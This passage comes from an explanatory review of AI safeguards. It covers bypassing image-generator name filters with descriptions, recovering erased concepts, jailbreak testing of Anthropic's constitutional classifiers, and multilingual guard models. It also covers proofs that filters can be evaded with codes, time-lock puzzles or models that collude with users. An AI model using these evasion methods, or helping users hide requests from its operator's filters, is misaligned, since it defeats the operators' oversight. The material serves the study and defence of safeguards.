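General ability hardly changed. Llama's score on maths problems in several languages went from 40.7% to 40.9%, and its score on general knowledge from 51.9% to 51.4%.

The benefit of choosing the right pathways depends on the model. In Llama, training the chosen pathways reduced unsafe replies on MultiJail from 31.9% to 5.0%. When Miao and colleagues trained an equal number of random pathways instead, the rate still fell to 9.0%, so the training examples alone accounted for most of the gain. In Qwen3 8B, training the chosen pathways reduced unsafe replies from 28.1% to 8.3%, while training random ones reduced them only to 26.9%.

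The researchers also left one language at a time out of the safety examples used to train Gemma 2 9B, then tested the model on that language. Across five languages, the average rate of unsafe replies on MultiJail fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. The rate for Nepali fell from 13.7% to 2.9%, while the rate for Bengali fell only from 13.0% to 7.3%. A developer can therefore protect some languages without collecting examples in them, but has to test each one to find out which.

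## Image generators that block a name but not a description

An image generator can refuse any prompt that names Mario, much as ChatGPT's filter blocked "David Mayer". But the character's owner objects to the picture, which a user can still request by describing Mario without naming him. Cartoon characters are a convenient test because people mostly agree on whether a picture shows Mickey Mouse, and such a picture puts nobody in danger. Image services still face legal risk, and a Chinese court has already held one liable for pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero.

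### Characters that appear without their names

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, chose 50 well-known characters, including Mario, Batman and Pikachu, and asked image generators for them with and without their names. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, judged whether each picture showed a copyrighted character. The main score is a count:

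$$\text{DETECT} = \sum_{C} d(C, I_C)$$

Here $I_C$ is the picture made for character $C$, and $d$ is 1 if GPT-4V recognises the character in it and 0 if not. A control that always produced a blank picture would get a perfect score of zero, so the researchers also measured consistency. This is the probability, according to another model, that the picture shows the general kind of thing requested, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse.

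Most of the results are for Playground v2.5, an older open model. It drew about 30 of the 50 characters when the prompt named them. Descriptions of about 60 words without the name produced 21 to 24, and five keywords produced about 20. The best keywords were those that most often appeared alongside the character's name in LAION, a large collection of captioned images from the web. For example, "videogame, plumber" was enough to produce Mario.

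Someone who types those two words may not want Mario. In the earlier cases, people reworded requests on purpose, but here a user can get the blocked content by accident, and blocking names can't prevent that.

Unlike descriptions, misspelled names mostly failed to produce the characters. When the researchers replaced one random letter in each name, Playground drew only 8 of the characters, and with three letters replaced it drew one. A list of names would miss these misspellings, but an operator would have gained little by adding them, and the descriptions would still have worked.

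OpenAI's DALL·E 3 rejected prompts that named the characters but drew some of them when given the 60-word descriptions instead. He et al. show examples but don't report how often this happened.

### Rewriting the prompt and steering away from the character

DALL·E 3 also had a language model that rewrote each prompt before the image model received it. To imitate this, the researchers gave GPT-4 an adapted copy of DALL·E's instructions. GPT-4 turned "Mario" into a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy mustache, a red cap and blue overalls. This removes the name but adds the kind of description that produces the character. Even so, rewriting reduced the number of characters generated from about 30 to 14. The rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained more of the five strongest keywords, 0.67 on average compared with 0.39 in those that did not.

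A negative prompt is a second text that tells the model what to avoid. These image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. At each step the model predicts the noise twice, once for the user's prompt ($\epsilon_p$) and once for the negative prompt ($\epsilon_n$), and combines the two:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_n + s(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_n)$$

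The guidance strength $s$ was 3 for Playground. Without a negative prompt, $\epsilon_n$ comes from an empty text.

Suppose each prediction has two numbers, one that pushes the picture towards Mario and one towards plumbers in general. If $\epsilon_p$ is (2, 1) and the empty text gives (0, 0), the result is (6, 3). If the negative prompt "Mario" replaces the empty text and gives (2, 0), the result is (2, 3). The push towards Mario falls by two thirds and the push towards plumbers stays the same.

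The table gives the number of characters out of 50 that GPT-4V recognised in Playground's pictures, averaged over three runs.

| Negative prompt | Prompt with the name | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| none | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| the character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| the name and ten keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Together the two methods removed about six in seven of the characters, but neither was enough alone. Consistency stayed between 0.72 and 0.81 in all eight conditions, so users who wanted a generic plumber, not the character, would still have got one. The combination left between 1.7 and 4.7 characters in three other open image models. It did worse in VideoFusion, a video model, where the count fell from 28.3 to 11.3.

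The general phrase "Copyrighted character" had no effect as a negative prompt by itself. Adding ten keywords for the particular character made it about as effective as the name, leaving 23.3 characters with the original prompts and 7.0 with the rewritten ones. A negative prompt therefore has to be specific to the character but doesn't have to include the name. Adding the name to the negative prompt also helps when the user's prompt doesn't contain it, and with 60-word descriptions it cut the count from 21 characters to 10.3.

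To add the name or the keywords, though, the operator has to work out which character the user has described. He and colleagues assumed this was possible in their main experiments, and separately tested two ways of spotting such requests. A language model asked whether a text resembled any copyrighted character caught 93.7% of 200 descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3% of 200 ordinary prompts. A search for similar entries in a database of descriptions caught 91.3% and wrongly flagged 4.4%. A prompt of two generic words would give either method much less information. But a false alarm does little harm, because the user still gets a picture.

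### Image and video tools in 2026

Companies have added safeguards since then, but descriptions still get past them. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) tested 14 widely used image models, 11 of them commercial, in March 2026. They wrote 1,809 prompts for 201 celebrities, characters and logos, and two thirds of these described the subject without naming it. All the commercial models refused some requests, at very different rates, but all 14 models readily produced recognisable characters, people or logos. The models refused requests for logos least often.

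The researchers warn that their prompts may have led to more refusals than ordinary prompts would, because a language model wrote the descriptions, and the prompts that named characters also gave details such as the film series. The researchers work for Sony, which owns characters and so has an interest in the subject.

A similar dispute arose over video tools. In February 2026 Disney accused ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, of supplying its video model Seedance 2.0 with "a pirated library" of Disney characters (The Decoder, *Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 is so good at copying Disney characters*). ByteDance promised stronger safeguards (Geo News, *Paramount and Disney derail viral AI videos featuring celebrities*) and announced them with the Motion Picture Association in August (Knapp, 2026, *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*; TechNode,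 2026, *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute*).

By October the newer Seedance 2.5 had improved markedly but still drew protected characters from prompts that didn't name them, according to the start-up VN.ai. Its results appear in a Russian news item, Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*. All 15 tools that VN.ai tested drew such characters at least once, and Midjourney v8.1 was the worst. The ranking deserves some caution because VN.ai's business is checking AI output for copyright violations and "at least once" is a low threshold, but the general finding agrees with Sony's.

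### Erasing a concept from the model

An operator with access to the model can try to remove the character itself. Retraining without pictures of it is expensive and may not work. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader generated by a model trained only on Creative Commons-licensed photographs, though the prompts named the characters. The model may have learned them from photographs of people in costume.

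Concept erasure edits a finished model so that it stops drawing a chosen concept. Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, describe where the edit usually goes. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and the network that removes the noise reads them through layers called cross-attention. Many erasure methods mainly change the matrices in these layers. If $W$ is such a matrix, $\mathbf{n}$ the vector for the unwanted name and $\mathbf{r}$ the vector for a harmless replacement, one common kind of edit looks for a new matrix $W'$ with

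$$W'\mathbf{n} \approx W\mathbf{r}, \qquad W'\mathbf{c} \approx W\mathbf{c}$$

for every concept $\mathbf{c}$ that the model should keep. The name now leads to the replacement.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the vector for "Mickey Mouse" is (1, 0), the vector for a description of him is (0, 1), and $W$ is the single row (5, 5). Either text then produces a signal of strength 5 for drawing him. An edit that cancels only the name changes $W$ to $W'$ = (0, 5). The name's signal falls to 0, but the description's stays at 5. A nickname with the vector (0.6, 0.8) partly overlaps with the name, so its signal falls only from 7 to 4. The edit does not change the layers that turn the signal into round black ears.

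Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, found this pattern in real models. They tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts, including objects, celebrities, art styles and brand logos. They prompted the models with each concept's name, with synonyms and nicknames, and with short and long descriptions. Most methods did noticeably worse when the prompt left out the name. For example, after they had erased "dog", a prompt about a loyal companion with a wagging tail still produced images of dogs.

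The gap may be larger than they measured, because their score counts every picture without the concept as a successful erasure, even if the description was too vague for the original model to draw a dog from it. Most erasure methods also did more damage to concepts that look similar to the erased one than to random concepts, which resembles over-blocking.

Tian and colleagues instead put an SAE into the text encoder and switch off features that fire on the unwanted concept, hoping to also cover synonyms. To protect ordinary pictures, they leave on any feature that also fires on a list of normal concepts. This could let descriptions of the unwanted concept through, because features for mice, gloves and red shorts would probably be among those left on.

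### An audit of what remains

If a description can bring back an erased concept, the edited model must still be able to draw it. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, looked for this ability without changing the prompt. They used six methods to try to erase each of 13 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old open model, which gave 78 combinations of method and concept. A test case qualified only if the original model drew the concept and the edited model failed to. Eleven combinations had too few qualifying cases, which left 67.

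For each combination they ran both models on pairs of prompts that differed in one thing, such as a cat or a dog in the same street. An SAE trained on the original model translated the activations of both into features. The researchers scored each feature by

$$V = A(1 - R)$$

where $A$ measures how consistently the feature told the two prompts apart in the original model, and $R$ is the share of that difference that survived the edit. A feature with $A = 2$ scores 1.8 if a tenth of the difference survived and 0.2 if nine tenths did. They took the ten highest-scoring features at each of three places in the network and added the original model's average differences for these 30 features to the edited model's activations while it drew.

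The researchers kept the weights, prompt and starting noise the same. As a control, they gave the same values to other, randomly chosen features. They counted a concept as recovered if a detector found it significantly more often than in the control, and by at least 20 percentage points. They tried two rules for choosing the three places. The first column of figures counts concepts recovered under either rule, and the percentages are average detection rates under the more successful rule.

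| Kind of concept | Combinations recovered | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 21 of 23 | 68% | 4% |
| Nudity | 5 of 5 | 66% | 5% |
| Art styles | 5 of 19 | 24% | 1% |
| Characters and logos | 9 of 20 | 17% | 1% |
| All | 40 of 67 | 40% | 2% |

The random control shows that not just any push of this kind brings the concept back. Characters came back much less often than objects, and the rate depended on the erasure method. Spider-Man returned in 55% of pictures after one method and in 3% after another.

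The location of the edit may matter too. Five of the six methods changed only the cross-attention layers, and the researchers recovered 35 of the 54 concepts those methods had targeted. The sixth method changed other layers instead, and they recovered 5 of 13. This fits the idea that editing how a model processes the prompt leaves its ability to draw the concept intact, though only one method in the comparison edited other layers.

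The audit can't show how much the edited model had kept by itself, because the added values come from the original model. In an early version of the test, when the prompt asked for a dog, the signal for cats made the cat detector fire on 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 3 under the random control. An edited model that draws a cat when it receives such a signal can still use information about cats, but some of that information came from the signal.

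The detectors also counted some flawed images as recovered, including four bicycle images in which repeated bicycle frames had replaced the person in the prompt. Shi and colleagues call the main results exploratory because they had seen some of the test results before settling on the method.

They therefore fixed everything in advance and ran a new test on one combination, cats after an edit to cross-attention. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures with the selected features and in none with random ones. The difference is smaller than the 20-point margin they had set, but the detector found a cat in only 21 of 48 pictures from the original model. In a separate sample, three people judged that 10 of 20 pictures showed both the cat and the scene in the prompt, compared with 1 of 20 for the control. A trial with a breed of dog on FLUX.1-schnell, a newer model, gave 11 of 48 against 8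 of 48, a difference that could easily be chance.

A failed recovery doesn't show that the concept is gone, either. When the researchers selected the cat features differently but kept the strength the same, the detector found a cat in 21 of 48 pictures instead of 8. An operator who relied on the first selection would have overestimated the erasure.

### Checking the finished picture

An operator can check the picture instead of the prompt, because a picture of Mario looks the same whether the user typed his name, described him or got him by accident. Hoag and colleagues note that Google's guidelines mention safeguards for celebrities on both prompts and images. *AMCR* (2025) moves the check into the generation process, so the system can change what it is generating before the picture is complete.

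The check itself makes mistakes. In a study by He and colleagues, six people labeled 200 generated pictures, and GPT-4V matched the majority's answer in 82.5% of cases. On 50 characters outside the original set, its accuracy was 80%. In both tests, GPT-4V was asked whether the picture showed any copyrighted character. When the question named the character, accuracy fell to 69% and 58.4%, perhaps because the name suggested the answer. An operator with a list of protected characters would therefore have done better not to ask about them by name. GPT-4V is an old model, and a current one may well be more accurate.

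He and colleagues' accuracy figure doesn't separate missed characters from false alarms. In their misspelling test, GPT-4V recognised a character in only 1 of the 50 pictures made from badly misspelled names, so it seldom raised false alarms over unrelated pictures. Many of its 35 errors on the 200 pictures were therefore probably missed characters, or false alarms over close lookalikes. If 100 of the 200 had shown a protected character and every error had been a miss, GPT-4V would have caught only 65 of the 100. GPT-4V also produced the counts for rewriting and negative prompts, so those may be too low as well, though the order of the methods would probably stay the same.

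Checking the picture also leaves persistent users a chance, because each attempt produces a new picture. If the check misses one picture of Mario in five and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of three gets through is

$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 0.49$$

and the user doesn't have to change a word of the prompt. The errors are probably not independent, since a check that recognises Mario once will tend to recognise him again, so the real figure should be lower.

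The check also takes time: GPT-4V needed 3.8 seconds per picture, compared with the 5.1 seconds Playground needed to draw one. Recognising a character isn't enough to decide whether to block the picture. The original Mickey Mouse of *Steamboat Willie* is out of copyright, but later versions were still protected when He and colleagues wrote. A check that can't tell the versions apart will block lawful pictures too, as a ban on his name would.

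## Filters that judge meaning and the proofs of their limits

A check on a finished picture works the same way whatever the user typed. A semantic filter is meant to work this way for text. It is a classifier trained to judge a text by its meaning instead of its words, so it should treat "umbrella", "brolly" and "the thing on a stick that people open when it rains" alike. How well it does this depends largely on its training examples.

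### Written rules and synthetic examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The filters start from a "constitution", a written set of rules listing the kinds of content to block and to allow. The umbrella company's constitution might block advice on choosing, buying and repairing umbrellas, and allow talk of raincoats, weather forecasts and umbrella organisations. The researchers call the list of allowed content essential for limiting over-blocking.

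A language model without safety training then writes requests of every kind on both lists, along with answers to them. The researchers vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and combining such changes, keeping each label the same. Unlike a word list, a classifier that has learned from some rewordings may recognise others. The classifiers generally caught more disguised requests when trained on more examples and more kinds of rewording, and larger classifiers did better than small ones.

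The 2025 design has two classifiers. One reads the request before the model answers, and also blocks attempts to arrange a coded reply. The other reads the reply as the model writes it. After every token it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off once the estimate passes a threshold. The system can't take back a decision to stop, so training gradually shifts from the separate estimates to the highest one so far:

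$$p_t = \max_{s \le t} \sigma(z_s)$$

Here $z_s$ is the classifier's raw score after token $s$, and $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. If the estimates after four tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, then $p_t$ is 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the reply ends at the third token. This would look to a user much like ChatGPT's broken-off replies about David Mayer, although here the trigger is an estimate of meaning.

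### What the 2025 filters stopped

Sharma and colleagues tested an early version with people and a later one with automated attempts. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the early version, looking for a universal jailbreak, a single way of asking that works for most forbidden questions in a subject. They had to get the model to answer ten questions and could win up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical for companies to use.

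The later version had smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and rules about chemical weapons only. The protected model refused 95% of attempts that used methods left out of its training, compared with 14% for the same model without the classifiers. The refusal rate in 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more compute.

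These are good results, but the thousands of hours of human testing and the low refusal rate come from tests of different systems. Anthropic's summary, *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, also mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty programme. Sharma and colleagues report none from their own programme, apart from an apparent success that relied on a programming error, so the summary may refer to a different one.

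### Judging a reply together with its request

A classifier that sees only the chatbot's reply can miss a coded message. Suppose a user asks the chatbot to call umbrellas "mushrooms", and it replies "shake your mushroom out before you fold it". The sentence is just odd on its own, but the request makes it clear that this is advice about umbrellas.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that testers could get past the 2025 design by scattering a request through harmless material or by having the model disguise its answer. The researchers replaced the design's two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the request and then judges each part of the reply in the context of the whole conversation. This worked better but used 50% more compute, because a larger model had to read the replies.

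To reduce the compute needed, they put a lighter classifier in front of it. The lighter one reads everything and sends about 10% of the traffic to the second classifier, which alone can refuse. Roblox's arrangement for chat messages is much like this and has the same weakness, which appears when the first stage confidently judges something harmful to be safe. The researchers therefore set the first stage to flag the vast majority of the harmful examples in their internal test data. They could do this because a false alarm there leads only to a second check. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. A newer second-stage classifier and better engineering accounted for a threefold saving, so the two-stage design cut compute by a little under half.

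The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe on the model's own activations. At each token $t$ the probe computes

$$z_t = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{a}_t + b$$

where $\mathbf{a}_t$ joins the activations from all layers, and training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$. The model has already computed these activations in order to write its reply, so the probe costs almost nothing. By the researchers' estimate, such a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion.

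During training, the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd token couldn't trigger an alarm. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4, which still counts as harmless. They also gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. Without this weighting, if two replies both began "before you leave the house, look at the sky" and only one went on to discuss umbrellas, the probe would learn to give that opening a 50% chance of harm.

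If the probe's score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, the system runs the larger classifier and combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 combine to give −0.25, so the classifier's negative score narrowly outweighs the probe's positive one. Combining the two scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

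The table compares the four systems. A serious weakness is a method that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
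| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the last system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The company also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, but this compares the system's 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 paper, which tested a system with different rules and a different model. In the table, which includes a rebuilt version of the older design, refusals fell only from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the cascade without a probe refused the least. The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, gives 0.036% because it presents that cascade as the production system. All these rates count every refusal in ordinary traffic, including any correct ones.

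The evidence for better protection is weaker than the falling rates suggest, because the testers found so few weaknesses. If the last system had been no better than the first, they would have found an average of 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, but about 12% of the time they would have found one or none. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and prizes changed. Together, the three newer systems had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the first. This is somewhat stronger evidence that judging the whole exchange helps.

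### Converting text to a plain form first

An operator can also simplify a text before any filter reads it. Normalisation replaces different written forms of the same thing with one standard form, for example by turning ⓤⓜⓑⓡⓔⓛⓛⓐ into plain letters, exchanging a Cyrillic "а" inside a Latin word for a Latin one, and removing invisible characters. If $N(x)$ is the standard form of text $x$ and the filter $F$ sees only that form, then

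$$N(x) = N(y) \;\Rightarrow\; F(N(x)) = F(N(y))$$

so two rewordings with the same standard form always get the same decision. For these rewordings, the filter is as consistent as Broomfield's team requires, whether it is a word list or a trained classifier.

Normalisation works best for changes that a table of characters can undo. Decoding is riskier because it can turn one ordinary word into another. A program that tried all 25 shifts of the alphabet would find "umbrella" in "vncsfmmb", but it would also turn "cheer" into "jolly", so a ban on either word would block the other. No table could supply a standard form for a synonym or a description.

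A language model can, at least in principle, turn a reworded request into plain English. In the guardrail of Broomfield and colleagues, a model first rewrites the user's text and pictures as a plain English instruction without answering it. The chatbot then answers this plain version. If it refuses, the user gets the refusal. Otherwise, the chatbot answers the original message. The method relies on the chatbot's safety training working best on plain English, which is probably the form it was trained on most.

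They tested it on OpenAI's GPT-4o with requests in pictures of text:

| System | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| with NeMo Guardrails, from Nvidia | 7% | 42% |
| with rewriting | 6% | 17% |

Rewriting gave about the same protection as Nvidia's product with far fewer false alarms. The test covered only two ways of disguising a request, both with several pictures, so it provides little evidence about synonyms or translations. The harmless set was also small, with 90 instructions. A harmless message needs three runs of the model: one to rewrite it, one to answer the plain version and one to answer the original. Broomfield and colleagues recommend a rewriting model at least as capable as the chatbot. A weaker one might miss a meaning that the chatbot then finds in the original.

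### Filters in ten African languages

Anthropic and Broomfield's team tested their own filters, while *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight from other developers, along with seven general language models, in ten African languages. The researchers started from questions by 155 experts from six African countries, including health workers, teachers and lawyers. GPT-5 wrote rules suited to each question's subject and country, and other models wrote conversations in which a chatbot either followed or broke them. The researchers then used Google Translate to produce the African-language versions and discarded poor translations.

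The table gives F1, a score that combines precision and recall, as a percentage for all eight filters and one general model. The first five filters come with fixed categories of harm, while the next three can apply rules that an operator supplies.

| Filter | All in English | Conversation translated, rules in English | Both translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
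| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (general model) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |

Every filter except PolyGuard did worse outside English. The scores are easy to overrate, because a filter that flagged everything would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 67 if half the conversations break a rule, as the researchers' method suggests. CultureGuard and DynaGuard scored barely higher than that when the conversations were translated and the rules were in English.

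Eleven of the 15 models did better when the rules stayed in English. An operator with Hausa-speaking customers might therefore do best to write the filter's rules in English. But in every language, the researchers' own quality scores were lower for the translated rules than for the translated conversations, so poor translation may explain part of the difference.

Filters with similar F1 scores can also make different kinds of mistakes. *BabelSafe* (2026) compared 11 multilingual filters, including two versions of Meta's Llama Guard 3 that had almost the same F1 on one part of the test, 0.48 and 0.50. The smaller version flagged 46% of the unsafe content and 46% of the safe content, so its flags were useless for telling the two apart. The larger version flagged 34% of the unsafe content and only 3% of the safe content, so an operator could use it as one safeguard among several.

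Filters work much better in well-resourced languages. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces a rival filter, PolyGuard and the stricter setting of Qwen3Guard scored between 84 and 90 on requests in each of nine languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Those tests use general categories of harm, so the gap between these scores and the African results reflects differences in the rules as well as the languages. To extend coverage, *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages by similarity and trains a filter on translations into 13 of them, in the hope that it will also work in the other 87.

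The pattern is less consistent for a chatbot's own refusals. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

### A code that the filter cannot undo

More training data could narrow many of these gaps. But Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that one gap would remain no matter how good the training is, because the same text can mean different things to different readers.

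The argument covers all texts up to some maximum length, with $P$ as the set of allowed ones. It has two main assumptions. First, if a text is forbidden, any reversible transformation of it is also forbidden for a user who can undo the transformation. This is reasonable, since advice about umbrellas is still advice about umbrellas in Italian if the user reads Italian. Second, the model can apply any transformation the user specifies. The filter receives only the output, not a list of the transformations the user can undo.

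Now suppose that $P$ contains at least one text $a$, "the train leaves at noon", and leaves out at least one text $b$, "take an umbrella". Some reversible transformation $g$ exchanges the two, so that $g(b) = a$. When the filter sees the sentence about the train, the model may have started from the sentence about the umbrella and applied $g$. A user who knows $g$ can recover the original, so by the first assumption the sentence about the train is forbidden. But it was in $P$, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning works for any pair, so only two possibilities remain:

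$$P = \varnothing \quad \text{or} \quad P = \text{all texts}$$

The filter must block everything or nothing.

The proof is valid, but it defines "forbidden" much more strictly than any operator would. Under its definition, a sentence is forbidden if some user might take it to mean something else, however unlikely that is. An operator who tolerates a small risk can allow the remark about the train.

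Exchanging two sentences is also a poor way to learn anything, because the user must already have the forbidden sentence to set up the exchange. To get new information, the user needs a transformation that works on sentences nobody has seen yet. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers would normally have to rely on such a general method. Simple methods, such as shifting every letter, produce text that looks like nonsense, which a filter could block. The theorem therefore matters most in practice if a general method can produce text that looks ordinary.

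A filter that sees the whole exchange might also notice the user explaining the code. Glukhov and colleagues argue that such a filter still has limits, using Rice's theorem from the theory of computation. If some programs have a property that concerns what programs do and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. When a user's request contains a program that transforms the text, the filter would have to work out what the program does, and no method can do this for all programs.

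Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. They point to virus detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice. A filter could block every program it can't analyse, but it would then block more harmless programs. The operator could even restrict the chatbot to replies approved in advance, which would also avoid the limit set by the first theorem, but the chatbot would then be more like a list of frequently asked questions than a language model.

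Users could also get around a filter that judged each conversation perfectly. A user could ask about handles, metal ribs and waterproof cloth in three separate conversations and combine the answers. Each answer is harmless by itself, and the user supplies the plan that connects them.

### A filter with less computing power than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider disguised requests that look ordinary. Their argument uses time-lock puzzles from cryptography, which are quick to make but take a set, much longer time to solve, even with many computers running in parallel. Cryptographers have proposed several such puzzles, all of which depend on unproven assumptions about which calculations have no shortcut.

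The main theorem concerns a filter on the user's prompt and makes these assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- Its builder may have trained it by sending the model prompts, but it has no access to the model's weights or internal workings when in use.
- Ordinary prompts vary a great deal.
- The filter has to let nearly all of them through.

Under these conditions, for any source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a second source of prompts that make the model produce harmful output and that no such filter can tell apart from the innocent ones.

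The idea is that the harmful request is inside a puzzle that the model has time to open and the filter doesn't. If the puzzle takes ten seconds, the model has twenty and the filter has one, the filter must decide before anyone could know what the puzzle contains. It can't block all puzzles either, because it can't tell a prompt with a puzzle from a prompt without one. In the terms of coverage and over-blocking, this means

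$$\Pr[\text{filter blocks a hidden request}] \approx \Pr[\text{filter blocks an innocent prompt}]$$

A filter that blocks one innocent prompt in 2,000 would catch about one hidden request in 2,000. A filter would have to block half of the innocent prompts to catch half of the hidden requests.

The theorem proves that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues designed the model in the proof to open puzzles, and they admit that this behaviour may be contrived. Two further theorems cover models that cooperate with the user, for instance through a shared secret key. The filter then fails even if it is as powerful as the model, but a model that helps users evade its operator's filter is a more serious problem than rewording.

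Another theorem covers filters that edit a prompt instead of rejecting it. It depends on a watermark, a hidden pattern in a text, that survives the filter's edits. A watermark might survive light spelling corrections, but it would be much less likely to survive a complete rewrite in plain English.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, and it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. In this proof they choose the definition of harm along with the model, so that nobody can recognise harmful text in a practical amount of time. They write that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers. The theorem is therefore more relevant to advice whose consequences are hard to foresee than to a reply about umbrellas,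 which most readers would recognise at once.

### Worst cases and filters inside the model

Both groups prove that a filter must fail in some case, but neither estimates how often. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, in which a flaw that had seemed theoretical led to the theft of over $60 million.

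The tests of Anthropic's filters measure less extreme cases. Skilled people with money at stake rarely got past the newer filters, but this result reflects only the methods they tried. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. The paid testers had found none that answered every question in detail, so their results alone would have made the cascade look safer than it was.

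The proofs also don't cover every filter. Ball and colleagues' main theorem assumes a filter much weaker than the model, while Broomfield's team used GPT-4o to guard GPT-4o. Ball and colleagues object that an operator with such a capable filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would still have to make sure the filter was safe. A company that trusts its model to recognise a plain request, but not a disguised one, can answer this objection by running the same model twice, once as the filter and once to respond to users, if it is willing to pay for both.

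The probe avoids the theorem's limit with less compute, because the theorem also assumes that the filter can't access the model's internals. If the model has to decode a request to answer it, the decoded meaning should be somewhere in its activations, which the probe reads after the decoding. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety. This doesn't rule out a probe inside the model, but there is no guarantee that a linear probe will find the meaning.

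The probe let through roughly 1.4% of harmful attempts in about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing, almost as few as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe's errors also differed more from that classifier's errors than the errors of two separate classifiers differed from each other. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions, and nobody had designed the exchanges to fool a probe.

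Anthropic says a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its final output. People tested the complete system, but the company gives no separate test of this claim. It is also unclear how well one probe works across languages, because English directions give a weak signal in some languages.

### What rewording costs the user

A user who disguises a request also makes it harder for the model to answer well. Cunningham and colleagues measured this in Claude Opus 4 with two methods that split up the question and disguised the answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other.

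The loss is even larger after allowing for guesses. With four options per question, guessing gives 25%, so the share of the model's advantage over guessing that survived was

$$\frac{32.3 - 25}{74.2 - 25} \approx 0.15 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{49 - 25}{74.2 - 25} \approx 0.49$$

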